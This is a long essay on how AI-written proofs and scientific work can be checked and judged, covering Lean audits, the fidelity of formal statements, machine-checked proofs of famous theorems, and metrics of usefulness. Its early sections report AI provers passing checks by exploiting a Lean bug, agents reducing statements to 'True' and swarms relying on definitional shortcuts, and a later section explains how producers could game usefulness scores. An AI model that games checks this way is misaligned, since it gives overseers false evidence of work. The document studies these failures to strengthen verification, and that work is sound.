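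### Accepted proofs that proved nothing

Two audits from 2026 show how AI systems can get past weak checks. The first, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026), tested a small model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, on 659 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the model appeared to solve 44. The software counted a problem as solved if the proof compiled and did not contain the word "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing step. When Bodla and Yang used Lean to list the axioms behind each proof, they found that 19 of the 44 relied on `sorryAx`, the axiom that stands for a missing step, which left 25 real proofs.

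The model had exploited a bug in `apply?`, a command that searches the library for a useful result. The bug let the command leave a gap in a proof without triggering the usual warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the developers fixed it in Lean 4.20, but Bodla and Yang were using version 4.15. Two other models in the same tests produced no such proofs, so the figure of 19 in 44 applies only to one model and one old bug. Checking a proof's list of axioms is still a general remedy, because the list exposes a missing step however the producer hid it.

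The other audit, a case study of cheating in autonomous research swarms by Davide Paglieri and colleagues, examined a large group of AI agents working on Lean tasks and found a fault that no list of axioms would reveal. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) summarises the result: 34 of the 71 tasks were accepted because of a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. Such a shortcut changes what the statement means, as the missing "+ k" did, so the proof itself can be sound.

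The table shows which checks catch which faults.

| Fault | Kernel | List of axioms | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step that breaks the rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| A placeholder or extra axiom in place of a step | No | Yes | Yes |
| A definition that the producer changed | No | No | Yes |
| A mistake in the intended statement itself | No | No | No |
| A correct theorem that nobody wants | No | No | No |

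### How often the statement is wrong

Statement fidelity means that the formal statement expresses what people meant by the informal one. AI systems often fail at it even when Lean accepts their work. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Agent*, tested a system that translates theorems from theoretical computer science. Nearly all its translations of 143 theorems compiled, but only 57–62% were faithful. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports that three models produced acceptable translations 20–33% of the time in a single attempt, and 58–65% of the time when they could search the library and revise their work after seeing Lean's error messages.

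A successful proof doesn't settle the matter either. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 statements that a system had written and proved while checking answers to mathematics problems. About 74% were true and not trivial, but only about 43% were faithful to the problem, a rough estimate based on one person's reading of 45 examples. For a problem whose answer was 129, one statement was that some number greater than 125 equals 129, which is true whatever the problem was.

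Misstated problems are over-represented among solved ones, as with the Erdős problems. Suppose 900 of 1,000 formal statements are faithful to the original problems, and a model can prove 10% of the faithful statements and 80% of the unfaithful ones, because the mistakes made them easy. It will then prove 90 faithful statements and 80 unfaithful ones, so nearly half of its accepted proofs will be of the wrong theorem.

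People make these mistakes too, and some come from quirks of Lean. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 and 2/0 both equal 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in five widely used collections and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 possible faults, 398 of which came with a machine-checked certificate that the statement was impossible to prove or trivially true. Some of the variants overlap, so the same fault may be counted more than once.

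A translation can also accurately reproduce a mistake in the source. One of the problems gives x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x, as the general solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. For n = 1, this makes x = 2 and y = 5, but then the left side of the equation is 28 and the right side is 40. The source had swapped x and u, and a more careful translation into Lean would not have corrected the error.

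Larger projects can hide more serious faults. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents translated a verified compiler, one that people had already proved correct, from another proof language into Lean. The first audit of the whole project found 1,091 statements that the agents had reduced to "True", which is trivial to prove. The main build had also appeared to compile the project but had left out all the translated files. The team restored the statements before moving on to the proofs.

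Whether a translation is faithful is partly a matter of judgement. *Fyan* (2026) describes a case in which human experts accepted a translation because the source textbook assumes throughout that its spaces have finite dimension. An automatic audit rejected the same translation because the assumption wasn't in the statement. Both decisions are reasonable. They differ on whether a reader may use the rest of the book to interpret the statement.

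A formal proof can show people that an intended theorem is true even if the formal statement doesn't match the theorem exactly, as long as the statement implies it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a Lean statement as defective because it omits a textbook's assumption of finite dimension, which they believe the theorem needs. But the theorem, which concerns linear maps, also holds in infinite dimensions if one accepts the axiom of choice, as Lean's users normally do. A proof of the more general statement would therefore also prove the textbook's theorem.

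### Checking the statement

The easiest remedy is to use a statement that experts have already examined. Mathlib defines several famous conjectures, and its maintainers have compared those definitions with the usual mathematical versions. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone could redefine the natural numbers and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. For a theorem that isn't in Mathlib, the maintainers want a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.

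People can also test definitions, much as they test software, by trying to prove that a new definition has the properties it should have and excludes what it should exclude. DeDeo and Duede quote a leader of a project to formalise a theorem about packing spheres, who calls such testing "certainly not foolproof". It can build confidence that a definition is right, but it can't provide the certainty that the kernel's check provides for a proof.

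Another safeguard is to settle the formal statement before trying to prove it. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) describes using this method to build a Lean library of results about numerical computing. One AI agent writes the formal statement. Other agents then check separately whether it implies the original claim and whether the claim implies it. In more extensive reviews, an agent that hasn't seen the source translates the Lean back into prose, and another agent compares the translation with the source. The agents that write the proof may not change the statement or its definitions.

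Fountoulakis and colleagues acknowledge that several reviewing agents can make the same mistake. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for formalising textbooks, gives this as a reason to have people examine every theorem or lemma used as a target in its proof-writing tests. Model reviewers help sort the statements, but people decide whether to accept them.

LeanTrail, a tool for auditing finished projects, divides the work differently. For each theorem in a paper, ordinary software finds possible counterparts in the Lean code, and a language model judges whether any expresses the same claim. Software then traces everything the proof depends on to check for missing steps, and the model has no influence over that result. In *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested LeanTrail on 98 definitions and results from three projects, and it classified about 92%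 of them correctly.

These methods check a theorem but not the written argument that came with it. DeDeo and Duede illustrate the difference with a faulty proof that there is no largest prime. It supposes that N is the largest prime, multiplies all the whole numbers up to N, adds 1, and concludes that the result is prime because nothing from 2 to N divides it. But if N is 5, the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. Lean has correct proofs of the theorem, but they don't fix this argument. A student who learned it from a page marked "verified in Lean" would have learned a faulty proof.

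FaithSieve uses Lean to find such mistakes in prose. It breaks a written proof into small steps and picks out the earliest suspicious ones. It then turns each of these into a claim to check, usually by translating it into Lean. Because Lean might prove a different claim from the one in the text, FaithSieve first gives the translation a faithfulness score,

S = √(P × C) × H,

where P measures how well the translation keeps the assumptions, C how well it keeps the conclusion, and H how faithful it is overall. All three run from 0 to 1. If a translation drops one of four assumptions and is otherwise perfect, P is 0.75 and S is about 0.87. If it keeps every part but reverses the direction of the argument, H might be 0.1, which makes S 0.1 too. Lean's result counts as evidence only when the translation scores well enough.

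In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the system of that name could find the first error in a proof, or report that there was none. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, it was exactly right on 81.4% of 350 olympiad-style proofs, compared with 72.3% when the same model judged the proofs directly. On 200 university-level proofs, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. But a language model assigns the faithfulness scores, so only part of FaithSieve's verdict is independent of AI judgement.

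### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a formal version of their argument in about eleven days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives its size as 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and both comparator and nanoda accepted it.

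People occasionally suggested priorities or encouraged the agents, but the only mathematics or Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. To know what the agents proved, a reader needs to understand only that line and the definitions it depends on, which involve nothing harder than whole numbers and powers.

The agents also wrote the statements of all the intermediate theorems and checked one another's, which caught several false ones early. A mistake in one of these statements could have wasted time, but it couldn't have made the final theorem false, because the kernel checked the whole chain. Such a mistake would matter to anyone reusing the intermediate results. A mathematician who wanted to use the formal version of Barry Mazur's theorem, one of the deep results the proof needs, would have to read its statement first, because the agents proved only the special cases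 needed for Fermat. According to Anthropic, the code isn't yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

A formal proof may be more useful when people are less sure of the original. Fountoulakis and colleagues report that on 26 October 2026 the company Axiom announced a complete Lean proof, about 43.1 million lines long, of the classification of finite simple groups. With a formal proof, nobody has to take the experts' word that the errors in the written proof can be fixed. But the theorem's statement takes much more work to read than that of Fermat's Last Theorem, because it has to define every group on the list, including 26 that fit no general pattern.

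### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Everyone knew in advance that Fermat's Last Theorem was true. That wasn't so for the Riemann hypothesis when Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that the release had no paper, only a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code.

Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions that people should ask about any AI-written Lean proof. 新智元 describes how the Lean community answered each of them:

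- Is the statement right? Alpöge had used Mathlib's existing version of the hypothesis, which specialists in Lean and number theory had already examined.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did, on machines with about 100 GB of memory, and they all obtained identical copies of the exported proof.
- Has someone slipped in a changed definition or an extra axiom? The community wrote a short file that imported only Mathlib and restated the hypothesis. Comparator and a separate tool called con-leche confirmed that Alpöge had proved that statement.
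- Could the kernel be wrong? Several independent kernels checked the exported proof, a file of 61.6 GB. Nanoda accepted it in under 28 minutes.

The next day the community expressed "full confidence" in the proof, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland separately compiled all 175,187 files and found that the five main theorems used only the three standard axioms.

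The part people had to read was very short. In Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, if the zeta function ζ is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Mathlib excludes 1 because ζ has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value at every input. A reader also has to trust the definition of ζ, which is harder than anything in Fermat's statement. Mathlib's proofs that its ζ behaves as it should, for example that ζ(2) = π²/6, provide some reassurance.

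A much shorter version, of 76,000 lines, followed on 25 November. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports computer checks that confirmed both versions and showed that the proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ. Rubinstein, too, could check the proof without following its argument.

### Certified proofs that nobody can read

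The mathematician David Bessis objects that certified proofs nobody can read don't contain ideas people can use. The Riemann proof was a good example when it first appeared. Yicai reports an estimate that its 17 million lines would fill more than 250,000 pages of ordinary mathematical text. The number theorist James Maynard expected the proof to hold up but thought mathematicians would need time to understand it. On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still had no complete explanation for human readers.

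One reply is that an answer can be useful without an explanation. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, a computer can determine with certainty whether a number n is prime by running a fixed series of quick tests. Eric Bach later showed that about 2(ln n)² tests are enough. People can now rely on this method without reading the proof of the hypothesis. The practical gain is small, because a 2,048-bit number would need about four million tests and other methods already gave certainty. Number theorists gain more. Many of their published theorems assumed some version of the Riemann hypothesis, and the theorems that needed only the cases now proved no longer depend on that assumption.

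This reply limits Bessis's objection but doesn't refute it. As with the answers from Rav's oracle, people can apply the result but may have no new method for proving the next theorem.

Another reply is that machines can shorten and explain their proofs later. The 76,000-line version is about 220 times shorter than the original and appeared within five days. At the same number of lines per page, it would fill about 1,100 pages, which a determined group of specialists could read.

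A shorter formal proof isn't always easier to understand. Chen and colleagues describe a proof that needs a number C at least as large as both A and B. The original proof used the larger of the two, but their system used A + B + 1 because an automatic arithmetic procedure could then finish the argument. That made the proof simpler for Lean, though a person would probably find the original choice more natural. DeDeo and Duede compare the written and formal proofs of a result in combinatorics, the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. The written proof has 17 labelled results, and the Lean version has at least 910 declarations. Even when people can follow each declaration, they still have to work out which few contain the idea.

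Formal proofs can also help in proving further results. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that researchers can reuse the definitions and lemmas that others have added to Mathlib. AI agents benefit too. Fountoulakis and colleagues gave an agent 60 statements from research papers to prove, with and without access to their machine-written library. When the library contained at least two substantial results that would help, access cut the average time by 62%. When it contained none, access made the agent 2.6% slower. The agent gained from the library without anyone having to understand its proofs, but people benefit only if they have some use for what the agent proves.

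Bessis's objection is therefore strongest against a proof that answers a question nobody much needed answered, in code nobody can reuse. It is weaker against the Riemann proof, because mathematicians had wanted the answer since 1859 and because, as Tao has pointed out, Alpöge can help explain the ideas.

### Whether only the statement is left to judge

In *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, an AI judge assesses only the formal statement once a checker has accepted the proof. This is nearly right if the aim is to find out whether a theorem is true. The Lean community certified the Riemann proof without anyone having to read the argument. Judging the statement is also a much smaller task. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, and that people can measure an AI judge's error rate by rechecking a random sample of its decisions.

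The claim applies only to work that has a complete formal proof. Chen and colleagues counted 121 problems in theoretical computer science among the results OpenAI released in October 2026, and 22 of them lacked a complete formal proof. Their system later completed the proofs for three of these. For the other 19, somebody still had to judge at least part of the written argument.

Confirming that a formal statement matches the intended conjecture is only a small part of judging a proof's usefulness, because the conjecture may be one that nobody cares about. An AI judge would also need to consider whether a slightly more general theorem would help many more people, and whether an engineer could meet the theorem's conditions in practice. For readers who want to learn from the proof, it would have to judge the written explanation, which the proof checker's certificate doesn't cover.

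The two versions of the Riemann proof establish the same hypothesis, and independent checks have confirmed both. A judge that looked only at the statement would have to rate them equally. But one is far longer, and anyone hoping to learn how the proof works would much prefer the shorter one.

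## Whether a machine can measure usefulness

A judge recommending one version of the Riemann proof would need to measure what each could do for a reader. Researchers have suggested several measures that a machine can compute. None relies on asking people how useful they found a piece of work, which is an advantage because people often misjudge that.

### Whether a solution helps with the next problem

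Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, score a solution by what a language model can do after reading it. The model reads a problem and a proposed solution, and then tries related problems whose answers people already know. If C is the solution and there are m related problems, its Consequence-Based Utility is

U(C) = [p₁(C) + p₂(C) + … + pₘ(C)] / m,

where pᵢ(C) is the chance that the model solves the i-th related problem after reading C. Son and colleagues estimate these chances by running the model many times. If it solves one related problem in 48 of 64 attempts and another in 16 of 64, U is (0.75 + 0.25)/2, or 0.5.

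One of their problems concerns the Coxeter group of type D₈, a finite group generated by reflections. The task is to add up certain elements of an algebra built from the group, square the sum and find the total of the resulting coefficients. The sum behaves like the number 1, so squaring it changes nothing, and the answer is the number of elements in the sum. This equals the number of "left cells", the pieces into which a standard construction divides the group, and D₈ has 11,504 of them. An AI followed the same argument almost to the end, but then confused left cells with irreducible representations, the basic ways a group can act on a space, and got the wrong answer, 170.

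A related problem is to answer the same question for type E₇. A model that has read the correct solution can apply its method, which is to count left cells, but one that copies the wrong solution will count representations and get E₇ wrong too. The mistake is easy to overlook in the text but shows up when the model applies the method.

University mathematicians wrote 70 original problems, each with up to two variants to serve as related problems, and received about $600 for each problem with its variants and solutions. The best AI model tested solved 47% of the problems. Son and colleagues collected nine AI-written solutions to each problem, four correct and five wrong. When GPT-OSS-120B scored each solution from 1 to 10 as an ordinary judge, its top choice was correct for 67.2% of the problems. When the same model instead made the same number of attempts at related problems, the solution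 with the highest utility was correct for 76.3%. Three other models also chose better this way.

Part of the improvement came from wrong solutions that the ordinary judge overrated. Son and colleagues examined 112 such solutions, which had above-average scores from that judge but below-average utility. In 80 of them, the writer had skipped steps that a reader would need in order to reconstruct the argument. The ordinary judge also undervalued the mathematicians' solutions, which were often terse. It scored them above the average wrong solution on only 49% of problems, compared with 83% for utility.

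On 77 easier, contest-level problems, the ordinary judge did better than utility. With the smaller model GPT-OSS-20B, the judge's top choice was correct 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for utility. The model could often solve the related problems whichever solution it had read, so good and bad solutions earned similar utility scores. Scores are also similar when the related problems are too hard, because the model fails them all.

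The contest result also shows that the score measures usefulness to the model receiving help, which can differ from usefulness to people. A clear solution to a contest problem may teach a student a great deal even if GPT-OSS-20B doesn't need it. As models improve, fewer problems will be hard enough for them to benefit from help. Researchers could use a weaker model as a stand-in for a student, but they would have to check that the same explanations help both.

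Son and colleagues tested their scores only against whether each solution was correct. Suppose one solution to the D₈ problem gives only the correct answer, 11,504, and another explains the method perfectly but miscopies the number at the end. The explanation would probably earn the higher utility, and most readers would learn more from it, but in this test ranking it higher would count as a mistake. The 76.3% therefore measures how well the scores identify correct solutions, not how well they predict usefulness, even to other models.

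The formula also leaves out how well the model would do without the solution. This makes no difference when comparing solutions to the same problem, because that baseline is the same for all of them. But anyone choosing among 722 papers on different topics would have to subtract the baseline, or the papers with easy related problems would score highest.

The known answers are the independent standard here, since neither the producer nor the model can change them. They are also the hardest thing to supply. In another test, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the related problems, and utility again scored higher than the ordinary judge, 72.1% to 45.0%. But the "known" answers in that test were answers that three AI models had agreed on, so mistakes the models shared could have affected the result. A theorem in a new subject may have no related problems that anyone has solved.

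### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff avoids the need for related problems by learning from choices mathematicians have already made. Contributors to Mathlib have singled out some of its roughly 237,000 hand-written theorems in three ways. They list 3,205 as the main results of their files, link to some from lists such as the hundred famous theorems, and refer to 1,684 by names such as Fermat's little theorem. The three groups overlap very little.

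For each theorem, Gangloff computed 15 features that are available as soon as somebody has proved it. They include the length of the statement, the number of assumptions, the length of the proof relative to the statement, and the longest chain of earlier results that the proof rests on. Others measure how many subfields the proof draws on and how surprising a language model finds the wording. Each feature is a percentile within the theorem's subfield, so that a long proof in algebra competes only with other proofs in algebra. The theorem's score is a weighted sum,

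I(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w₁₅φ₁₅(x),

where φᵢ(x) is the i-th feature of theorem x and the weights w are the ones that best separate the theorems people singled out from the rest. The table shows how often several scores rank a singled-out theorem above another from the same subfield. Guessing would give 50%.

| Score | Main results | Curated lists | Named results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use alone | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
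| Longest chain of earlier results alone | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| AI judge that sees the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| All 15 features | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| All 15 features and the AI judge | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

The AI judge did three to five points better when it could also read the proof. It then roughly tied with the features on main results and named results, and beat them by 4.5 points on curated lists. Gangloff thinks the judge has an advantage on curated lists because it knows which results people teach and survey, something nobody can work out from the theorem itself.

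Weights fitted to the three groups together retain 91–99% of the improvement over guessing that each group's own weights achieve. For main results, the shared weights rank 75.8% of pairs correctly and the group's own weights rank 78.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so the shared weights retain 25.8 of the 28.3 points gained. They rank theorems higher when their proofs are long relative to their statements, rest on a deep chain of earlier results, and draw on several subfields.

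These labels have an advantage over a survey because they record decisions that mathematicians made for their own purposes. But they mark interest, and Gangloff's results suggest that interest and usefulness are quite different. Later use is the weakest score in the table and adds almost nothing to the 15 features, though it should predict mathematicians' choices well if they singled out the theorems that other proofs need.

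A test on Metamath, another library of formal proofs, gave a similar result. The shared weights from Mathlib predicted which theorems were on Metamath's list of a hundred famous results almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath. But they scored 41.6%, worse than guessing, on results with names that don't come from a person. Most of these are elementary laws, such as the commutative law. The weights rank the commutative law low because its proof is not deep, though few facts in mathematics are more useful.

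The labels leave out the needs of applied mathematicians and scientists, who Gangloff acknowledges are not represented. They could miss the value of work like the QR algorithm, a standard way for a computer to find the eigenvalues of a matrix, which are numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Venkatesh describes the algorithm as fundamental to numerical analysis, but when he informally asked other pure mathematicians, very few knew it.

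The score is also poor at choosing between similar theorems. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 singled-out results, such as special cases and weaker versions. Without features that revealed what people had later chosen, the score ranked the real theorem first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% by chance. That advantage almost disappeared on kinds of variant not used to fit its weights. A judge would therefore need something else to decide whether a slightly more general theorem would help more people.

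### Making the rest of mathematics shorter

In *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician*, Bengio and Malkin (2024) look for a measure of usefulness that needs no human labels. They propose that a new theorem is useful if adding it to the known ones gives a better summary of everything that can be proved. A good summary is short, and many provable statements can be proved from it in a few steps.

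For example, suppose that nobody knows a formula for 1 + 2 + … + n, and that "a few steps" means at most five. People can reach the sums only up to n = 6 by adding the numbers one at a time. The theorem that the sum is n(n + 1)/2 takes one line to state and brings infinitely many statements within reach. Anyone can now find the sum in four steps, however large n is, by putting in the value of n, adding 1, multiplying and halving.

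The length of the summary matters because otherwise a producer could join a thousand theorems with "and" and call the result one very powerful theorem. The joined theorem is about as long as the thousand separate ones, so joining them doesn't make the summary shorter.

Nobody can compute this measure exactly, because it involves every provable statement. Bengio and Whitammer suggest looking at how, and how often, people use a theorem as a practical substitute. One of Gangloff's measures of later use is of this kind. If a theorem has a statement of length s and a proof of length p, and u later proofs use it, then stating it once saves

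(u − 1)p − s

compared with writing its proof out every time. With p = 200, s = 20 and u = 6, the saving is 980 symbols. As the table shows, measures based on later use are a poor guide to which theorems mathematicians single out. They work better for definitions. Later use picked out the main definitions in Mathlib in 67.7% of pairs, compared with 60.9% for features available when someone wrote the definition and 54.9% for the AI judge. Mathematicians seem to value a definition for what it makes possible, which is much closer to usefulness, but a judge can't observe that on the day the definition appears.

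A summary that is short for a machine may not help a person. Bengio and Whitammer point out that people can keep only a few items in mind at once, which may force them to compress what they know into abstractions. A short theorem with many consequences would suit such a mind. But a machine has different limits, so different abstractions may suit it.

Venkatesh compares his own solution of an olympiad problem with one by AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. The problem asks for which positive integers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for all large n. Venkatesh began by working with remainders after division by a prime number, because most of school algebra, including division, still works there. AlphaProof went straight to remainders after division by ab + 1, which is usually not prime. This deals with all the prime factors of ab + 1 at once, so in a sense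 it is the more compressed argument. But division can fail when the number isn't prime. With remainders after division by 6, for example, 2 × 3 and 2 × 0 are both 0, so the 2 cannot be cancelled. Venkatesh says working this way causes him some mental stress. A trained number theorist can easily translate between the two solutions, but the more compressed one does not come naturally to a person.

A more serious problem is that almost nobody wants most provable statements. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) give the example of taking a few propositions and repeatedly joining every pair from the previous round with "and". Ten propositions become roughly 100 after one round, 10,000 after two and 10³² after five. If every provable statement counts equally, a theorem could score well by providing shortcuts to worthless statements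 like these.

The natural remedy is to give more weight to statements that people care about, but then the weights have to come from people. Bengio and Whitammer do something similar when they suggest testing a related measure with theorems held back from Mathlib or statements chosen for their teaching value. Barkeshli and colleagues accept compression as one way for an AI system to rank its discoveries, but also want independent checks, including evaluation by people. Once somebody has specified a purpose, compression may still be a good measure of how efficiently a theorem serves it. Bengio and Whitammer leave applications outside mathematics for later work.

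### When interests and concepts change

Weatherall and Wolfson's warning that mathematicians' interests change applies most directly to Gangloff's weights, which come from past choices. Gangloff has some evidence on how quickly such weights go out of date. Weights fitted to Mathlib's curated lists at four earlier dates ranked the typical theorem added within the next two and a half years above 87–89% of the theorems not yet on a list. In a separate test, weights fitted to research papers from 2010–2018 did as well as newly fitted weights at predicting which results authors would state in their introductions in 2025–26.

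These results are reassuring for periods of about a decade. The features probably last because they aren't tied to a particular subject. Mathematicians could lose interest in one field and take up another while still preferring theorems that rest on a long chain of earlier results. But Weatherall and Wolfson are thinking of changes over fifty years, and most of the later additions to the lists were already well known. The evidence also comes almost entirely from mathematics that people wrote. A long proof used to be a sign that the theorem was hard, because somebody had to write it, but length is a much weaker sign when a machine can produce millions of lines in a few days.

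Venkatesh gives a reason to expect faster change. Mathematicians invent concepts partly to make large arguments fit in a human mind, and machines can now do some of that work by taking over routine calculations. In an appendix to a paper, he once helped build an elaborate theory just to find out whether a number was positive or negative. He likes the theory but says he and his co-authors would not have built it if a machine could have given them the answer. If people no longer need many of their present concepts, they may value different theorems. Venkatesh thinks mathematicians of today and those of the near future might barely understand each other.

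Mathematicians have rewritten their concepts before, and useful work has been neglected as a result. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high-school teacher, solved a famous problem of Gauss using functions that Heinrich Weber had favoured because they were convenient for calculating by hand. Mathematicians disregarded the proof until after Heegner's death, when others had proved the same result and his argument turned out to be essentially sound. Imprecise passages in Weber's work and Heegner's position as an outsider counted against him, and Venkatesh suggests that Weber's style, which had gone out of fashion, may have too. Number theorists later developed Heegner's approach into an important theory. A judge that had learned the taste of the 1950s could easily have made the same mistake.

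Consequence-Based Utility can adapt to new interests more easily, because people can replace the related problems with ones they care about now. It has more difficulty with new concepts. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, argues that scoring ideas by what follows from them works only once somebody has an idea of the right kind to score. Turing had to see that mathematics could describe the work of a human clerk following rules before anyone could compare ways of formalising computation. This mainly limits producers, since a judge doesn't have to invent what it judges. But a judge that received Turing's paper in 1936 would have had few solved problems about his machines to test it with.

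A machine may still be able to measure usefulness, but people would have to keep supplying new problems or new choices, and the measure would be least reliable for the work that changes mathematics most.

### Training producers on the score

A measure that works well on existing mathematics may stop working once AI developers train producers to score highly on it. Tao's warning about measures that become targets applies to each of these measures, though their weak points differ.

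A producer trained on Consequence-Based Utility could attach a table to its solution of the D₈ problem, listing the number of left cells for every small Coxeter group. The test model could then look up E₇ and answer correctly, even if the solution explained nothing. Drawing the related problems at random from a set too large to tabulate, after the producer has finished, would prevent this. The producer could still learn to write in whatever way is easiest for the test model to use, which people might find unpleasant to learn from.

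Gangloff's weights would be easier to exploit. They give higher scores to long proofs, deep chains of results and a variety of subfields, so a producer could replace a simple argument with a valid detour through three other fields. This would raise the score without changing the theorem, and readers would be worse off. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which takes only a few lines, would score lower than a padded version. The 17-million-line Riemann proof would probably also score at least as high as the 76,000-line version. Shortening every proof before scoring it would help, if the developers had a program that could do so reliably.

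Bengio and Whitammer's full measure is in principle harder to fool than the practical substitute, because it counts the length of everything the producer adds. Under the substitute, in the example with p = 200 and s = 20, a producer could write 1,000 throwaway theorems that all use its lemma. That would raise u from 6 to 1,006 and the apparent saving from 980 symbols to 200,980. Search engines and journals have had similar trouble with links and citations. Counting only the uses that people choose to make would prevent this trick, but it would mean waiting for those uses.

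Choosing works by score can cause a milder form of the problem, even if no producer trains on the score. Suppose a score is the sum of a work's true usefulness and a random error, and both vary by the same amount. If someone picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 works, on average half of its lead over a typical work will be error, though it is still likely to be more useful than most.

A score based on what people could do after reading a work would be harder to manipulate, for the same reason that Tao thinks authors and their tools can't bring about acceptance on their own.

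### Testing what people can do

Son and colleagues' design, with people in place of the language model, suggests a fuller version of the test in which students try random exercises after reading an explanation. The researchers would first decide whom the work is meant to serve, such as graduate students in number theory. They would randomly divide a group of these people in two. Half would study the new work, and the other half would spend the same time with whatever was already available on the subject. A week later, everyone would try a random selection of related problems with known answers, and the people marking the answers would not know who had read what. The usefulness of the work, for these readers and these problems, would be

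average score with the work − average score without it.

The comparison group takes account of both the time that reading costs and what people could have learned anyway.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture would be a good subject. One group could receive only the polynomial map, and another the map with Tao's explanation. Both could then try to decide whether similar maps are counterexamples. If the group with the explanation did better, that would be evidence that the explanation had given them some understanding they could use. For work aimed at engineers, the task might be to adapt a code to a noisy channel. The pacemaker proof gives patients nothing to read, so researchers would have to compare how often the devices fail with and without the verified software.

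Such a test needs a lot of people. Suppose readers solve 40% of the problems without a work and 55% with it. If each person tried one problem, a study would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each person tried four, about 70 per group might be enough, allowing for the fact that some people are better at all the problems. Testing 722 papers separately would then take more than 100,000 participants, but many research fields have only a few dozen specialists.

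A more realistic plan would be to test a sample of works on people and use the results to check the easier measures. With 30 works and 140 participants for each, researchers could compare the measured gains with Consequence-Based Utility, Gangloff's weights or an AI judge's predictions. Even this would give only a rough answer, because if the measured correlation were 0.6, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. But the test would probably expose a judge whose predictions were unrelated to what people gained, and repeating it with new problems every few years would show whether a good judge's predictions had gone out of date as people's interests changed.

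Producers could also learn to teach to this test by preparing readers for the kinds of problem that researchers like to set. They would still have to help people do something, but the test would miss uses that nobody had thought of yet.

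## Judging scientific work, where no proof checker exists

Every sentence and calculation in a paper about a new protein can be sound, and the protein can still fail to bind to its target. No program can determine whether it binds by checking the text, so somebody has to make the protein and test it.

### Experiments, replications and predictions

Experiments are an independent standard, because neither the AI system that designed a protein nor the AI judge that approved it can decide whether it binds. But experiments are slower and less certain than proof checkers. Nanoda checked the Riemann proof in under half an hour, while a laboratory has to buy materials, grow cells or recruit patients. Two careful laboratories may also disagree, unlike two runs of a proof checker.

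Some errors come from chance. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. By common statistical standards, an experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports an effect that isn't there 5% of the time. The scientists will get 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones, so only 64% of their positive results will be right. If they repeat the 125 experiments that came out positive, about 64 true hypotheses and two false ones will pass again, so 97% of the repeated positive results will be right.

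Many published results don't recur when the study is repeated. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported its attempts to replicate 100 psychology studies. Nearly all the original studies had found statistically significant effects, but only 36% of the replications did. A failed replication doesn't always mean that the original was wrong, because the people repeating a study may do it differently without realising.

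Repeating a measurement cannot remove a fault that is present every time. In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos travelling from Switzerland to Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. They had timed thousands of neutrinos, but a loose fibre-optic cable had distorted the measurements. Physicists using other detectors in the same Italian laboratory, with their own equipment, found that neutrinos did not travel faster than light.

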